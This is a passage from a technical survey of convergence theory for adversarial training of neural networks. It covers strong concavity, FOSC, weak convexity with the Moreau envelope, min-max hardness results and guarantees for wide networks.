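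At least part of the floor is a real effect of approximate attacks, as an example shows. For the loss 10θx′ − x′²/2 with x′ between −0.1 and 0.1, L = 10 and μ = 1. At θ = 0.01 the maximizer is x′ = 0.1 and the gradient of φ is 1. An attack that returns x′ = 0 has a FOSC value of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The gradient in θ at that input is 10x′ = 0, so training stops even though the squared gradient norm of φ is 1, half of what the theorem allows.

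### Strong concavity from a distance penalty

Wang and colleagues modelled their proof on Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, who create strong concavity by changing the inner problem. Instead of confining the attack to a radius, they charge it for distance. For each training point x, the attack maximizes

ℓ(θ, x′) − (γ/2)‖x′ − x‖²

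over all x′, where the distance is Euclidean and γ sets the price. If the gradient of the loss in the input changes by at most L_x times the change in the input, the loss can curve upwards by at most L_x. The penalty curves downwards by γ. When γ exceeds L_x, the difference is strongly concave with μ = γ − L_x, and gradient ascent converges quickly to the single maximizer.

An example is the loss θx′ − x′²/2, with training point 0 and γ = 1. The penalty replaces |θ|, which has a kink at 0, with the smooth function θ²/2.

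Sinha and colleagues prove that training on the penalized objective converges to a near-stationary point at the same 1/√T rate as ordinary training on a smooth loss. If the attack comes within δ of the penalized maximum, the bound on the squared gradient norm levels off at 2L²δ/(γ − L_x). They write that approximate maximization has "a fixed effect on optimization accuracy, independent of T".

With the penalty, one can no longer choose the attack radius directly. At the penalized maximum, the gradient of the loss balances the gradient of the penalty, so the attack moves the input by the norm of the loss gradient divided by γ, which is farther where the loss is steeper. Because γ must exceed L_x, this distance is always less than the gradient norm divided by L_x. In the example, the attack at θ = 0.001 moves the input by only 0.001, although the original interval extended to 1.

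The penalized objective still gives a bound on φ(θ) for a fixed Euclidean radius r. The penalty for any input within r of x is at most γr²/2, so φ(θ) is at most the penalized objective plus γr²/2. For the example with r = 1 and θ = 0.001, this bound is about 0.5, while the true φ is 0.001. The bound is tight when r equals the distance that the attack moved. For a box, the bound can be useless because the corners are far from the centre. In a box of radius 0.3, the usual choice for images of handwritten digits, a corner is 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 from the centre. At the penalty that Sinha and colleagues used for digits, that distance adds about 26 to the bound, whereas guessing at random gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.3.

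They trained a digit classifier with ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and found afterwards that the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved the penalty to allow larger perturbations, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images, and they describe the method in that case as a heuristic like any other. The method matched or beat PGD training against imperceptible perturbations and did worse against large ones. The 98% applies only to the final network, whereas the theorem needs strong concavity for every training point at every θ reached during training.

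### Why the assumption fails for ReLU networks

Wang and colleagues' attack maximizes the plain loss, without a penalty, inside a box. For a ReLU network, that loss is not strongly concave. They say that one can verify their concavity assumption through the connection to Sinha and colleagues' formulation, but in that formulation the penalty creates the concavity.

A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions. Inside each region, the logits (the class scores before conversion to probabilities) are an affine function of the input, Ax′ + b. The cross-entropy loss is

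ln(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) − z_y,

where z is the vector of logits and y the correct class. This function is convex in z, and it stays convex when z is affine in x′. With two classes and one input, let a be the slope of the score difference and p the probability of the correct class. The second derivative of the loss is then a²p(1 − p). For a = 2 and p = 0.5 it is 1, while strong concavity would require −μ or less.

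Finitely many regions cover the allowed set, so at least one overlaps it in a set with positive volume. The loss is convex on that overlap, so it cannot be strongly concave on the whole allowed set. The assumption therefore fails for every ReLU network trained with cross-entropy, at every θ and every positive radius.

Convexity also reverses the bound that FOSC gives on the attack's error. A convex loss lies above its tangent planes, so if the allowed set fits inside one region, the true rise is at least as large as the predicted one and δ ≥ c. A FOSC value of 0.01 then guarantees that the attack missed the maximum by at least 0.01, rather than by at most 0.01 as in the concave case.

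The loss can bend downwards at the boundaries between regions, so it might be concave at a coarser scale. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) measured curvature at such a scale by comparing gradients a small but finite distance apart. It found that fine-tuning on adversarial examples sharply reduced the curvature and made the loss close to linear around the data. This is good for robustness but weakens the theorem's guarantee, because any μ would be tiny in a nearly linear loss and μ is in the denominator of the floor.

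Properties other than curvature can also keep an approximate maximizer near the true one. For a linear loss w · x′ on a box, an input whose loss is δ below the maximum lies within δ/m of the best corner, where m is the smallest absolute weight. In the opening example this bound is 0.002/0.001 = 2, the full width of the interval. The bound is useful only while every weight stays well away from zero.

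Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) prove in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* that, even for a linear classifier, an arbitrarily small change in θ can move the worst-case input in a box by 2r. This happens when a weight changes sign and the worst-case input jumps to a different corner. Strong concavity would limit the movement to L/μ times the change in θ. If the box is replaced with a Euclidean ball, the worst-case input of a linear classifier moves continuously, at a rate of at most r/‖θ‖, so φ is smooth as long as θ stays away from zero. Smoothness therefore depends on the shape of the allowed set as well as on the network.

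Recent theory has relaxed the smoothness assumption but still assumes concavity. In *An Efficient Stochastic First-Order Algorithm for Nonconvex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization*, Gao and Liu (2026) let the smoothness constants grow with the gradient, since neural networks may violate a fixed bound. They name adversarial training as an application, but their proof requires the inner problem to be μ-strongly concave. Proofs without this requirement need other assumptions and usually a more accurate attack.

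### Low FOSC values at poor inputs

FOSC can still be useful as a measurement when the theorem does not apply. Wang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 test images with PGD and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC value, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower values had higher average loss and lower accuracy. They also trained networks with different PGD step sizes. Losses on the training inputs were distributed almost identically across these networks, but the networks whose FOSC values were more concentrated near zero were more robust.

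However, a FOSC value of zero does not guarantee a maximum. It occurs wherever the gradient with respect to the input is zero, which includes flat regions and local minima. It also occurs at a corner of the box if every entry of the gradient points outwards, even if another corner has a higher loss. For the single neuron with θ = 4, the input x = 0 has a FOSC value of zero and a loss of zero, while the maximum loss is 15.21.

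The same failure affects attacks on full-sized networks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes gradient attacks that get stuck in flat regions although adversarial examples exist. The paper tests for this by removing the limit on the perturbation and running the attack again. Without the limit, the attack can reach inputs of every class, so if it still fails, it must be stuck.

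High FOSC values are more informative. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) tracked FOSC while training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. In some runs FOSC rose sharply. One of these unstable networks classified 28.7% of images correctly under a 10-step PGD attack but only 10.4% under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. A stable run with the same settings and a different random seed scored 24.4% and 20.3%. The unstable network would have ranked first on PGD accuracy alone, but the spike in FOSC showed that PGD was no longer converging on it.

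### Weak attacks early, strong attacks late

Wang and colleagues also used FOSC to control the attack during training. They had noticed that FOSC values were lowest early on, when PGD easily finds strong adversarial examples, and suspected that the network was overfitting to them. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs made the final network more robust. Their method, dynamic training, turns this into a schedule. In epoch t, PGD stops altering an image once its FOSC value falls to

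cₜ = max(c_max − t·c_max/T′, 0).

The CIFAR-10 experiments used c_max = 0.5 and T′ = 100, so the target fell steadily from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 epochs and stayed there for the last 20. PGD took at most 10 steps per image, even if it had not reached the target.

They compared this with standard PGD training and with an earlier curriculum method that increases the number of PGD steps as training proceeds. The table gives accuracy in percent at r = 8/255. C&W is a 30-step version of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

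| Network | Training | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer | Standard | 66.31 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| 8-layer | Curriculum | 72.40 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| 8-layer | Dynamic | 72.17 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| WideResNet | Standard | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| WideResNet | Curriculum | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| WideResNet | Dynamic | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

Dynamic training gained two to three points against PGD and less than one against C&W. The convergence theorem does not explain the gain. Its proof adds up the errors of individual rounds, so the floor depends on the average target in the schedule. That average is about 0.21 here, which puts the floor at 42 for L = 10 and μ = 1. Under this bound, a weak attack raises the floor in any epoch, so although the theorem allows weak attacks early in training, it gives no reason to prefer them.

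Later tests have also given little support to the idea that they improve robustness. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tried a simpler rule of the same kind, which stops PGD early and allows more steps in later epochs. On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network, accuracy on clean images rose from 82.5% to between 85.7% and 86.6%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.5% to between 46.0% and 46.6%. Increasing the radius gradually over the first 10 to 20 epochs made almost no difference. Pang and colleagues did not test the FOSC schedule itself, but they found that a slight change in weight decay, a routine training setting, can shift robust accuracy by more than 7 points, which is more than double the gain in the table.

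Weak early attacks are better justified as a way to save computation or stabilize training. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) uses FGSM for most of training and PGD for no more than the last 10 epochs, on the reasoning that any attack defeats an untrained network. *Amata* (2020) observes that the loss becomes steeper in the input as training proceeds, so later attacks need smaller steps or more steps. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) recommends starting with a small radius because a large one scatters the gradients in θ and makes training more sensitive to the step size.

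*DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025) used Wang and colleagues' schedule to fine-tune CLIP, a model trained on images and text, on a few examples per class. On photographs of pets, training with full-strength PGD collapsed to 4.8% accuracy on clean images, while the schedule gave 82.0% on clean images and 44.5% under attack. On a dataset of everyday objects, where full-strength training did not collapse, the schedule raised accuracy under attack from 61.0% to 72.9%. These tests used only standard PGD, the same attack that overestimated the robustness of the unstable TRADES network.

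## Approximate attacks when the inner problem is not concave

Without strong concavity, the loss can have several peaks in the input, and the gradient at a slightly suboptimal input can point the wrong way. Jin and colleagues prove a convergence theorem that assumes nothing about the shape of the loss in the input. It requires the loss to be smooth in the parameters and the attack to come within δ of the maximum in every round. It guarantees only that training gets close to a near-stationary point of the robust loss φ.

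### Weak convexity and the δ-inequality

Suppose that, for every allowed input x, the gradient of the loss in θ changes by at most ρ times the change in θ. Then the loss can curve downwards by at most ρ, so it lies above a parabola that touches it at θ:

ℓ(θ′, x) ≥ ℓ(θ, x) + ∇ℓ(θ, x) · (θ′ − θ) − (ρ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

Adding (ρ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss cancels this downward curvature and makes the loss convex in θ. Adding the same term to φ gives a maximum of convex functions, which is convex. A function is ρ-weakly convex if adding this term makes it convex. So φ is ρ-weakly convex whether or not the inner problem is concave, and so is its average over training points. A weakly convex function can have V-shaped kinks like the one in |θ| but not upside-down ones like the one in −|θ|.

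Now let the attack return a δ-approximate maximizer x̂, and let g be the gradient in θ at x̂. For any other parameters θ′, φ(θ′) is at least the loss at x̂, because φ is a maximum. The parabola bounds that loss from below, and at θ itself the loss at x̂ is at least φ(θ) − δ. Together these give

φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) − δ + g · (θ′ − θ) − (ρ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

This δ-inequality can hold even when g is far from a gradient of φ at θ, which can happen near a kink. In the earlier example with φ = |θ| and θ = 0.001, an attack that narrowly misses the maximum gives g = −1 instead of 1. The loss is linear in θ, so ρ can be zero, and the inequality becomes φ(θ′) ≥ −θ′. This holds for all θ′, with equality for negative θ′, where the gradient of φ is −1.

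A wrong gradient of this kind can still bring the parameters closer to better ones. Let θ̂ be any point with a lower robust loss. Expanding the squared distance after a step and applying the δ-inequality gives

‖θ − ηg − θ̂‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ̂‖² − 2η[φ(θ) − φ(θ̂) − δ − (ρ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²] + η²‖g‖².

In the two-parameter example, where φ = θ₁ + 3|θ₂|, a step along the wrong gradient near the kink raises φ but moves θ closer to (−10, 0), where φ is much lower.

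When ρ is positive, the bracket is positive only if θ̂ is better than θ by more than δ and close to θ. The convergence proof needs a way to choose such a θ̂ at every step.

### The Moreau envelope

The Moreau envelope of φ makes this choice by charging for distance:

M(θ) = min over θ′ of φ(θ′) + ρ‖θ′ − θ‖².

The penalty has twice the curvature needed to make φ convex, so the minimum occurs at a single point, θ̂. The envelope is smooth even where φ has kinks, and its gradient is 2ρ(θ − θ̂).

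Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate O(k^(−1/4)) on weakly convex functions*, explain why the size of this gradient is a good measure of progress. If ‖∇M(θ)‖ is at most ε, then θ̂ is within ε/(2ρ) of θ, its robust loss is no higher than that of θ, and φ has a subgradient at θ̂ of length at most ε. This means θ is near a nearly stationary point. They also point out that the more obvious measures, the excess of φ over its minimum and the length of its subgradients, need not tend to zero during training.

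The function |θ| illustrates the second failure. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so a run 0.001 from the minimum looks no closer to stationary than one 100 away. With ρ = 1/2, the envelope of |θ| is θ²/2 for θ between −1 and 1, and its gradient at θ = 0.001 is 0.001. Sinha and colleagues' distance penalty also turned |θ| into θ²/2, but by changing the attack. Training never has to compute the envelope, which is used only in the proof.

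### The theorem and its proof

Jin and colleagues' algorithm is adversarial training with a guaranteed attack. In each of T rounds, the attack returns a δ-approximate maximizer, and the parameters move by −ηg. At the end, the algorithm picks one of the T parameter settings at random and returns it. Let G be a bound on the length of g, let Δ be the excess of φ over its minimum at the start, and set η = γ/√T for some constant γ. Then the returned parameters θ̄ satisfy

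E‖∇M(θ̄)‖² ≤ 2(Δ + ρG²γ²)/(γ√T) + 4ρδ.

The best choice of γ makes the first term 4G√(ρΔ/T). This term bounds a squared norm, so halving the norm takes 16 times as many rounds. Longer training does not reduce the second term, so the total bound cannot fall below it.

The proof shows that each step lowers the envelope, apart from two small errors. Since M is a minimum over θ′, its value after the step is at most what θ̂ gives:

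M(θ − ηg) ≤ φ(θ̂) + ρ‖θ − ηg − θ̂‖² = M(θ) + 2ηρ g · (θ̂ − θ) + η²ρ‖g‖².

The δ-inequality at θ′ = θ̂ bounds the inner product by φ(θ̂) − φ(θ) + δ + (ρ/2)‖θ̂ − θ‖². The penalized function is strongly convex and has its minimum at θ̂, so φ(θ) exceeds φ(θ̂) by at least (3ρ/2)‖θ̂ − θ‖². The inner product is therefore at most δ − ρ‖θ̂ − θ‖², which equals δ − ‖∇M(θ)‖²/(4ρ). Substituting this gives

M(θ − ηg) ≤ M(θ) − (η/2)‖∇M(θ)‖² + 2ηρδ + η²ρG².

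The envelope can fall by at most Δ in total, so adding up the T rounds and dividing by Tη/2 gives the theorem.

Almost all of this argument comes from Davis and Drusvyatskiy, who proved the same bound without the floor for exact subgradients of any weakly convex function. Jin and colleagues added the δ. The original proof also covers random batches, where G² bounds the mean squared length of the batch gradient. *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* (2018) extends the analysis to a wider family of algorithms and describes them as approximate descent on the envelope. φ itself may rise at any step, as in the example above.

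As in the concave case, the floor depends on the attack's average error, here the average of δ over rounds and training points, so a bad miss is harmless if it is rare enough. With ρ = 10 and an average δ of 0.01, the floor is 0.4, which corresponds to a gradient norm of 0.63. Guaranteeing a norm of 0.1 would require an average δ of about 0.0001 and, with G and Δ equal to 1, around 6 million rounds.

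The floor does depend on ρδ, as a simple example shows. The loss is 0.2θx′ with x′ between 0 and 1, so φ is 0.2θ for positive θ and zero otherwise. At θ = 0.05, an attack that returns x′ = 0 falls short of the maximum loss by δ = 0.01. The gradient with respect to θ is zero at that x′, so training stops. With ρ = 2, the squared gradient of the envelope is 0.04, half the theorem's bound of 0.08. Stopping here does little harm, because φ is only 0.01 above its minimum.

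### Fixed and shrinking steps

The term η²ρG² in the proof explains why the step size has to depend on T. With a fixed η, training on |θ| can alternate between two values forever, even with an exact attack. The slope of |θ| has the same magnitude on both sides of the minimum, so the steps shrink only if η does. The gradient of a smooth function shrinks near its minimum, which shortens the steps even when η is fixed.

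In the theorem, η is constant during a run but smaller for longer runs. With γ = 1, a run of 100 rounds uses η = 0.1 and a run of 10,000 rounds uses η = 0.01, which keeps the final oscillation within 0.01 of zero. Shrinking η during the run also works. With steps of 0.1/√t from θ = 0.25, the parameter goes to 0.15, 0.079, 0.022, −0.028 and 0.016, and once it has crossed zero, its distance from zero never exceeds the size of the latest step.

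Changing the step size cannot remove the error that an inexact attack adds. The gradient has the wrong sign only if the attack returns an input x′ where θx′ is negative, and such an input falls short of the maximum by more than |θ|. So an attack accurate to δ can push θ away from the minimum only when θ is within δ of it.

### ReLU networks and global constants

The theorem requires a finite ρ, and ReLU networks do not have one. A simple example is −max(0, θ), which a network can produce by giving a ReLU unit an output weight of −1. If adding (ρ/2)θ² made this function convex, the average of the sum's values at −h and h would be at least its value at zero, which is 0. But that average is −h/2 + ρh²/2, which is negative for every positive h below 1/ρ, so no finite ρ works.

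Such kinks appear in ordinary losses too. *Inexact Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth and Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization and Applications* (Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2025) gives the example (1 − max(θ, 0))², which is the squared loss of a single ReLU unit with input 1 and target 1. This loss is flat for negative θ and falls with slope −2 just above zero. The kink remains after maximizing over inputs. If the attack can move the input between 0.9 and 1.1, the worst input for small positive θ is 0.9, and φ falls with slope −1.8. At θ = 0 the usual software returns a gradient of zero, so training stops even though a small increase in θ would lower φ.

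Smooth activation functions remove the kinks, but ρ and G may still be infinite over the whole parameter space. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b has squared loss (1 − ab)² at input 1 and target 1. The downward curvature of this loss grows without limit as a and b grow together. The theorem then applies only if the weights stay bounded during training.

### Bounding δ without concavity

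PGD has no guaranteed bound on δ when the inner problem is not concave. Under strong concavity, Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, show that the number of ascent steps needed to come within δ of the maximum grows only with log(1/δ). On a loss with several peaks, more steps may just bring PGD closer to a lower peak. For the single neuron with θ = 4, PGD from x = 0 misses the maximum by 15.21 however many steps it takes. With ρ = 2, the theorem's floor is then about 122, while the actual squared gradient of the envelope is 27, so the theorem is correct here but too loose to be useful.

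Sampling the allowed set densely can bound δ for a loss with many peaks. Let β be the greatest distance from any allowed input to the nearest sample. If the loss has a bounded slope, the best sample misses the maximum by at most an amount proportional to β. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*, reduce the error to order β². They add to the loss at each sample the gain that one gradient step is guaranteed to achieve, given a bound B on the curvature of the loss. Linear extrapolation from the sample nearest the maximizer, at most β away, predicts the maximum to within Bβ²/2. The guarantee subtracts at most another Bβ²/2 to allow for curvature, so the total error is at most Bβ². The actual loss after the step is at least the guaranteed value, so many random starts with one gradient step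 each would satisfy Jin and colleagues' condition with δ = Bβ².

The difficulty is the number of samples. For images of handwritten digits with r = 0.3, a grid with two values per pixel has 2⁷⁸⁴ points, about 10²³⁶, and still leaves β at 4.2. Luo and colleagues tested their method on a toy problem and on robust logistic regression with two data sets, where it gave a lower average robust test loss than plain sampling. Their version of adversarial training uses one perturbation for all training points, instead of a separate one for each. For larger problems, a formal verifier is the more plausible source of a bound on δ.

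Even with an exact attack and a smooth network, the theorem would not guarantee a low robust loss. The unit stuck at zero output in the first section is exactly stationary with φ = 1. This limitation also exists without an attacker, since no efficient method can find a nearly minimal value of a general nonconvex function, as *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) points out.

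### Weaker criteria for nonsmooth losses

Without weak convexity, the Moreau envelope may have several minimizing points and no gradient, so theorists have needed another measure of progress. Finding a point where φ has a short generalized gradient is intractable for general nonsmooth functions, as Shi and Luo (2026) recall in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*. They instead use Goldstein's criterion, which counts θ as nearly stationary if some weighted average of the gradients within a distance s of θ has length at most ε. For example, θ = 0.001 qualifies for the function |θ| with s = 0.01, because the gradients 1 and −1 both occur within that distance and average to zero.

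A Goldstein-stationary point can have an obvious descent direction. For −max(0, θ), the point θ = 0 is Goldstein-stationary because the gradient is zero just to its left, yet the function decreases with slope −1 to its right.

Shi and Luo prove convergence to such points without assuming weak convexity, but they still require the loss to be concave in the input. Their methods estimate slopes by comparing losses at randomly perturbed points, which takes very many loss evaluations in high dimensions. The bound on the number of evaluations for their guarantee on φ grows with the number of parameters to the power 5.5, which is a factor of 10³³ for a network with a million parameters.

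Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias also do not assume concavity, and they allow the inner maximization to be inexact. Each update runs the attack at two neighbouring parameter settings and uses the difference between the two losses to estimate a slope. If the settings are a distance s apart and each attack falls short of the maximum loss by up to δ, the attack error can change the estimate by up to δ/s. A smaller s approximates the true slope better but magnifies the attack error. Their method converges to a neighbourhood of a stationary point of a smoothed version of the loss. It still requires control over the attack error, which PGD does not provide.

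### The hardness of general min-max problems

Another approach is to look for a pair (θ, x) at which, to first order, no small change in θ lowers the loss and no small change in x raises it, instead of looking for the maximum. Gradient descent-ascent, which takes a descent step in θ and an ascent step in x each round, is stationary at exactly these pairs, but it does not always reach them. On the unconstrained loss θx, simultaneous steps of size η multiply the squared distance from the solution (0, 0) by 1 + η² each round, so the pair spirals outwards.

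Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved that finding an approximate pair of this kind is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The proof requires joint constraints, where the allowed values of x depend on θ. Adversarial training doesn't have such constraints, because the box around each image stays the same whatever the network's parameters are, though people often cite the result as a reason why adversarial training is difficult. Bernasconi and colleagues note that the original lower bound holds even for losses that are concave in x. Efficient algorithms exist for those losses when the constraints are separate, so the difficulty must come from the joint constraints. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled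 Constraints* (2024) proves hardness even for losses that are linear in each variable separately.

The case that resembles adversarial training remained open until 2026, when three papers addressed it:

- Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved PPAD-hardness when θ and x each range over a fixed box.
- Bernasconi and colleagues then proved that any algorithm that learns about the loss only by evaluating it and its gradient needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case. This bound does not rest on any unproved conjecture.
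- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, showed that high accuracy is hard to reach even when θ and x are single numbers. A deterministic algorithm needs a number of evaluations proportional to at least 1/√ε, so each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the cost by about three.

These results are consistent with Jin and colleagues' theorem, which counts only the updates to θ and assumes the maximization is done. The hardness results and the theorem also concern different kinds of solution. Jin and colleagues give the example of the loss 0.2θx − cos x, with x between −2π and 2π. Its maximum over x is lowest at θ = 0, where the maximizers are x = π and x = −π. The gradient in θ is 0.2π at the first and −0.2π at the second, so descent-ascent would not stay at either solution of the min-max problem. The hardness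 results also apply to the hardest loss functions that can be constructed, and the losses of trained networks may be easier.

One way to make the inner problem tractable is to assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, which requires the squared norm of the input gradient to be at least 2μ times the gap between the maximum loss and the loss at that input, for some constant μ > 0. The condition allows losses that are not concave, but every input with zero gradient must be a global maximizer. The neuron violates the condition at x = 0, where the gradient is zero but the loss is far below its maximum.

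*Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) shows that descent-ascent has limits even under the PŁ condition. Let κ be the smoothness constant of the loss divided by μ, and fix the ratio of the step size for x to the step size for θ. If this ratio is of smaller order than κ², the method can fail to find a stationary point of φ. For κ = 100, avoiding this failure requires an ascent step size on the order of 10,000 times the descent step size. Even with the best ratio, the number of evaluations under noisy gradients grows as κ⁴/ε⁴, whereas a smoothed variant of descent-ascent needs only about κ²/ε⁴.

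### The attack as a fixed algorithm

Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, avoid the unknown δ by changing the objective. Since no attacker can maximize a general loss exactly, they train against the attack that will actually run. If the attack A returns the input A(θ), the objective is the training-attack loss ℓ(θ, A(θ)), or the largest such loss over several attacks. This is an ordinary function of θ, and its gradient has two parts:

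∇ℓ(θ, A(θ)) = (gradient in θ with the input held fixed) + (effect of θ on the input that the attack returns).

Standard adversarial training drops the second part of the gradient, which comes from the attack's output changing with θ. Danskin's theorem justifies dropping it for an exact attack, but for a weak attack it can be large. For example, if the loss is θx − x²/2 and the attack makes one ascent step of size 0.5 from x = 0, it returns x = 0.5θ. The loss at that point is 0.375θ², and its gradient is 0.75θ. Standard training would treat x as fixed and use only 0.5θ.

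If the loss and the attack are both smooth in θ, Fiez and colleagues prove convergence to a near-stationary point of this objective in a number of gradient computations proportional to 1/ε⁴. The proof uses the same envelope argument, and the result has no floor. An attack that takes k steps of gradient ascent with step size α is smooth, but the bound on how fast its output changes with θ is (1 + αL)ᵏ, where L is the smoothness constant of the loss. With αL = 1 and 10 steps, the bound is 1,024. It grows only linearly in k if the loss is concave in the input, and does not grow with k if the loss is strongly concave.

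The theory does not cover PGD because its projection step is not smooth enough. The sign function is even less smooth, since its output jumps when an entry of the gradient crosses zero. Fiez and colleagues therefore used gradient ascent without projection or signs when they trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits against 10 steps of size 4. Training with the full gradient made the network more robust to both gradient ascent and an attack based on the Adam optimizer than training with the standard partial gradient did. Gradient norms did not grow exponentially with the number of attack steps, so the worst-case constants look pessimistic for this network.

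The theorem concerns the training-attack loss, so it gives no guarantee against stronger attacks. That loss can be zero while φ is high, as it is for the neuron. The second part of the gradient may make this outcome more likely, because it pushes θ toward values where the attack returns less harmful inputs. Tramèr and colleagues found that ordinary FGSM training can reach such degenerate minima without it. The digit experiment does not show whether this happened there, because both test attacks follow the input gradient and could fail for the same reason as the training attack.

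## Overparameterized networks and proofs that allow any attack

Most of the theorems so far require an accurate attack and guarantee only a near-stationary point. For very wide networks, Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues prove that training with any attack that returns allowed inputs reaches a low training-attack loss L_A. This guarantee does not cover the robust loss φ.

### Why a wide network is almost linear in its weights

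Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(θ, x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x).

Here σ is the activation function and each aⱼ is a fixed +1 or −1. Training changes only the weight vectors wⱼ, which together form θ. They start at random values θ₀, and the input x has length 1.

Suppose σ has a slope of at most 1, and this slope changes at a rate of at most 1. To first order, moving θ by a distance R then changes the output by up to R. Neuron j differs from its linear approximation by at most half the squared distance that wⱼ has moved, so the whole network differs from its linear approximation by at most R²/(2√m). With R = 1 and m = 10,000, training can change the output by up to about 1, while the linear approximation stays accurate to 0.005. An overparameterized network is wide enough for the linear approximation to stay accurate throughout training.

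A ReLU neuron is exactly linear in its weights until its input wⱼ · x changes sign. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, that input is typically about 1/√m at the start, and each weight vector can move by at most R/m^(2/3). Only neurons whose inputs start very close to zero can change sign, and these are a fraction of order R/m^(1/6) of the total. Zhang and colleagues conclude in Theorem 5.1 that the network's output stays within order R²/m^(1/6) of a function that is exactly linear in the weights.

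The bound has to hold at every input at once, because an attack could use any input where it fails. The proof checks a fine grid of inputs, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the input dimension d. Earlier bounds on the chance of failure at a single input were so loose that covering the grid required a width exponential in d. Zhang and colleagues show that this chance shrinks like exp(−m^(1/3)) for width m, so a width polynomial in d is enough.

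Both papers use a loss that is convex in the network's output. If the output is nearly linear in θ, the loss is nearly convex in θ. For any θ and θ̂ close to θ₀ and any allowed input x,

ℓ(θ̂, x) ≥ ℓ(θ, x) + ∇ℓ(θ, x) · (θ̂ − θ) − τ,

where the error τ shrinks as the network gets wider. Weak convexity gave the same inequality with an error of (ρ/2)‖θ̂ − θ‖², which could be large by the time θ̂ was far enough away to be a good solution. In a wide network, τ can be negligible over a region that contains one.

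### The regret argument

Let θₜ be the parameters in round t, and let ℓₜ(θ) be the average loss of parameters θ on the inputs that the attack returned in that round. Then ℓₜ(θₜ) = L_A(θₜ). Online learning theory studies settings like this, in which an opponent picks a new loss function every round and may see θₜ first. The regret is the learner's average loss minus that of the best fixed parameters in hindsight.

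Let θ̂ be any fixed parameters near θ₀, and let G bound the length of the gradient. Expanding the squared distance to θ̂ after a step and applying near-convexity gives

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ̂‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ̂‖² − 2η[ℓₜ(θₜ) − ℓₜ(θ̂) − τ] + η²G².

Summing over T rounds cancels all the distances except the first and the last. Dropping the last one and dividing by 2ηT gives

(1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(θₜ) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(θ̂) + ‖θ₀ − θ̂‖²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 + τ.

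Whatever inputs the attack returned, they were allowed inputs, so the loss of θ̂ on them is at most its robust loss. Therefore

(1/T) Σₜ L_A(θₜ) ≤ φ(θ̂) + ‖θ₀ − θ̂‖²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 + τ.

If θ̂ is within R of θ₀ and η = R/(G√T), the two middle terms add up to RG/√T, which goes to zero as T grows. If some network near θ₀ has a low robust loss, the average of L_A also becomes low.

This argument does not depend on the attack's accuracy. The proof for weakly convex losses had to relate L_A to φ at the current parameters, which added a δ term. Here φ appears only at θ̂, where the loss under any attack is at most φ(θ̂). A weak attack lowers the left side of the inequality and so makes it easier to satisfy. The argument even allows the attack to change discontinuously with θ, although this rules out the usual convergence proofs for gradient descent.

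### Gao and colleagues' theorem

Gao and colleagues apply this argument to deep ReLU networks. The network has H trained layers of m neurons each, and its first and last layers keep their random initial values. After every step, a projection pulls back any layer whose weights have moved farther than R/√m from their initial values. The projection never increases the distance to a θ̂ within this limit, so the regret bound still holds.

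Let θ̂ be the network with the lowest robust loss in the region. Theorem 4.1 says that, with high probability over the random start,

min over t of L_A(θₜ) ≤ φ(θ̂) + ε,

under the following conditions, all up to constant factors:

- The width m is at least R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ and at least d².
- The step size η is ε/(mH²).
- The number of rounds T is R²H²/ε².

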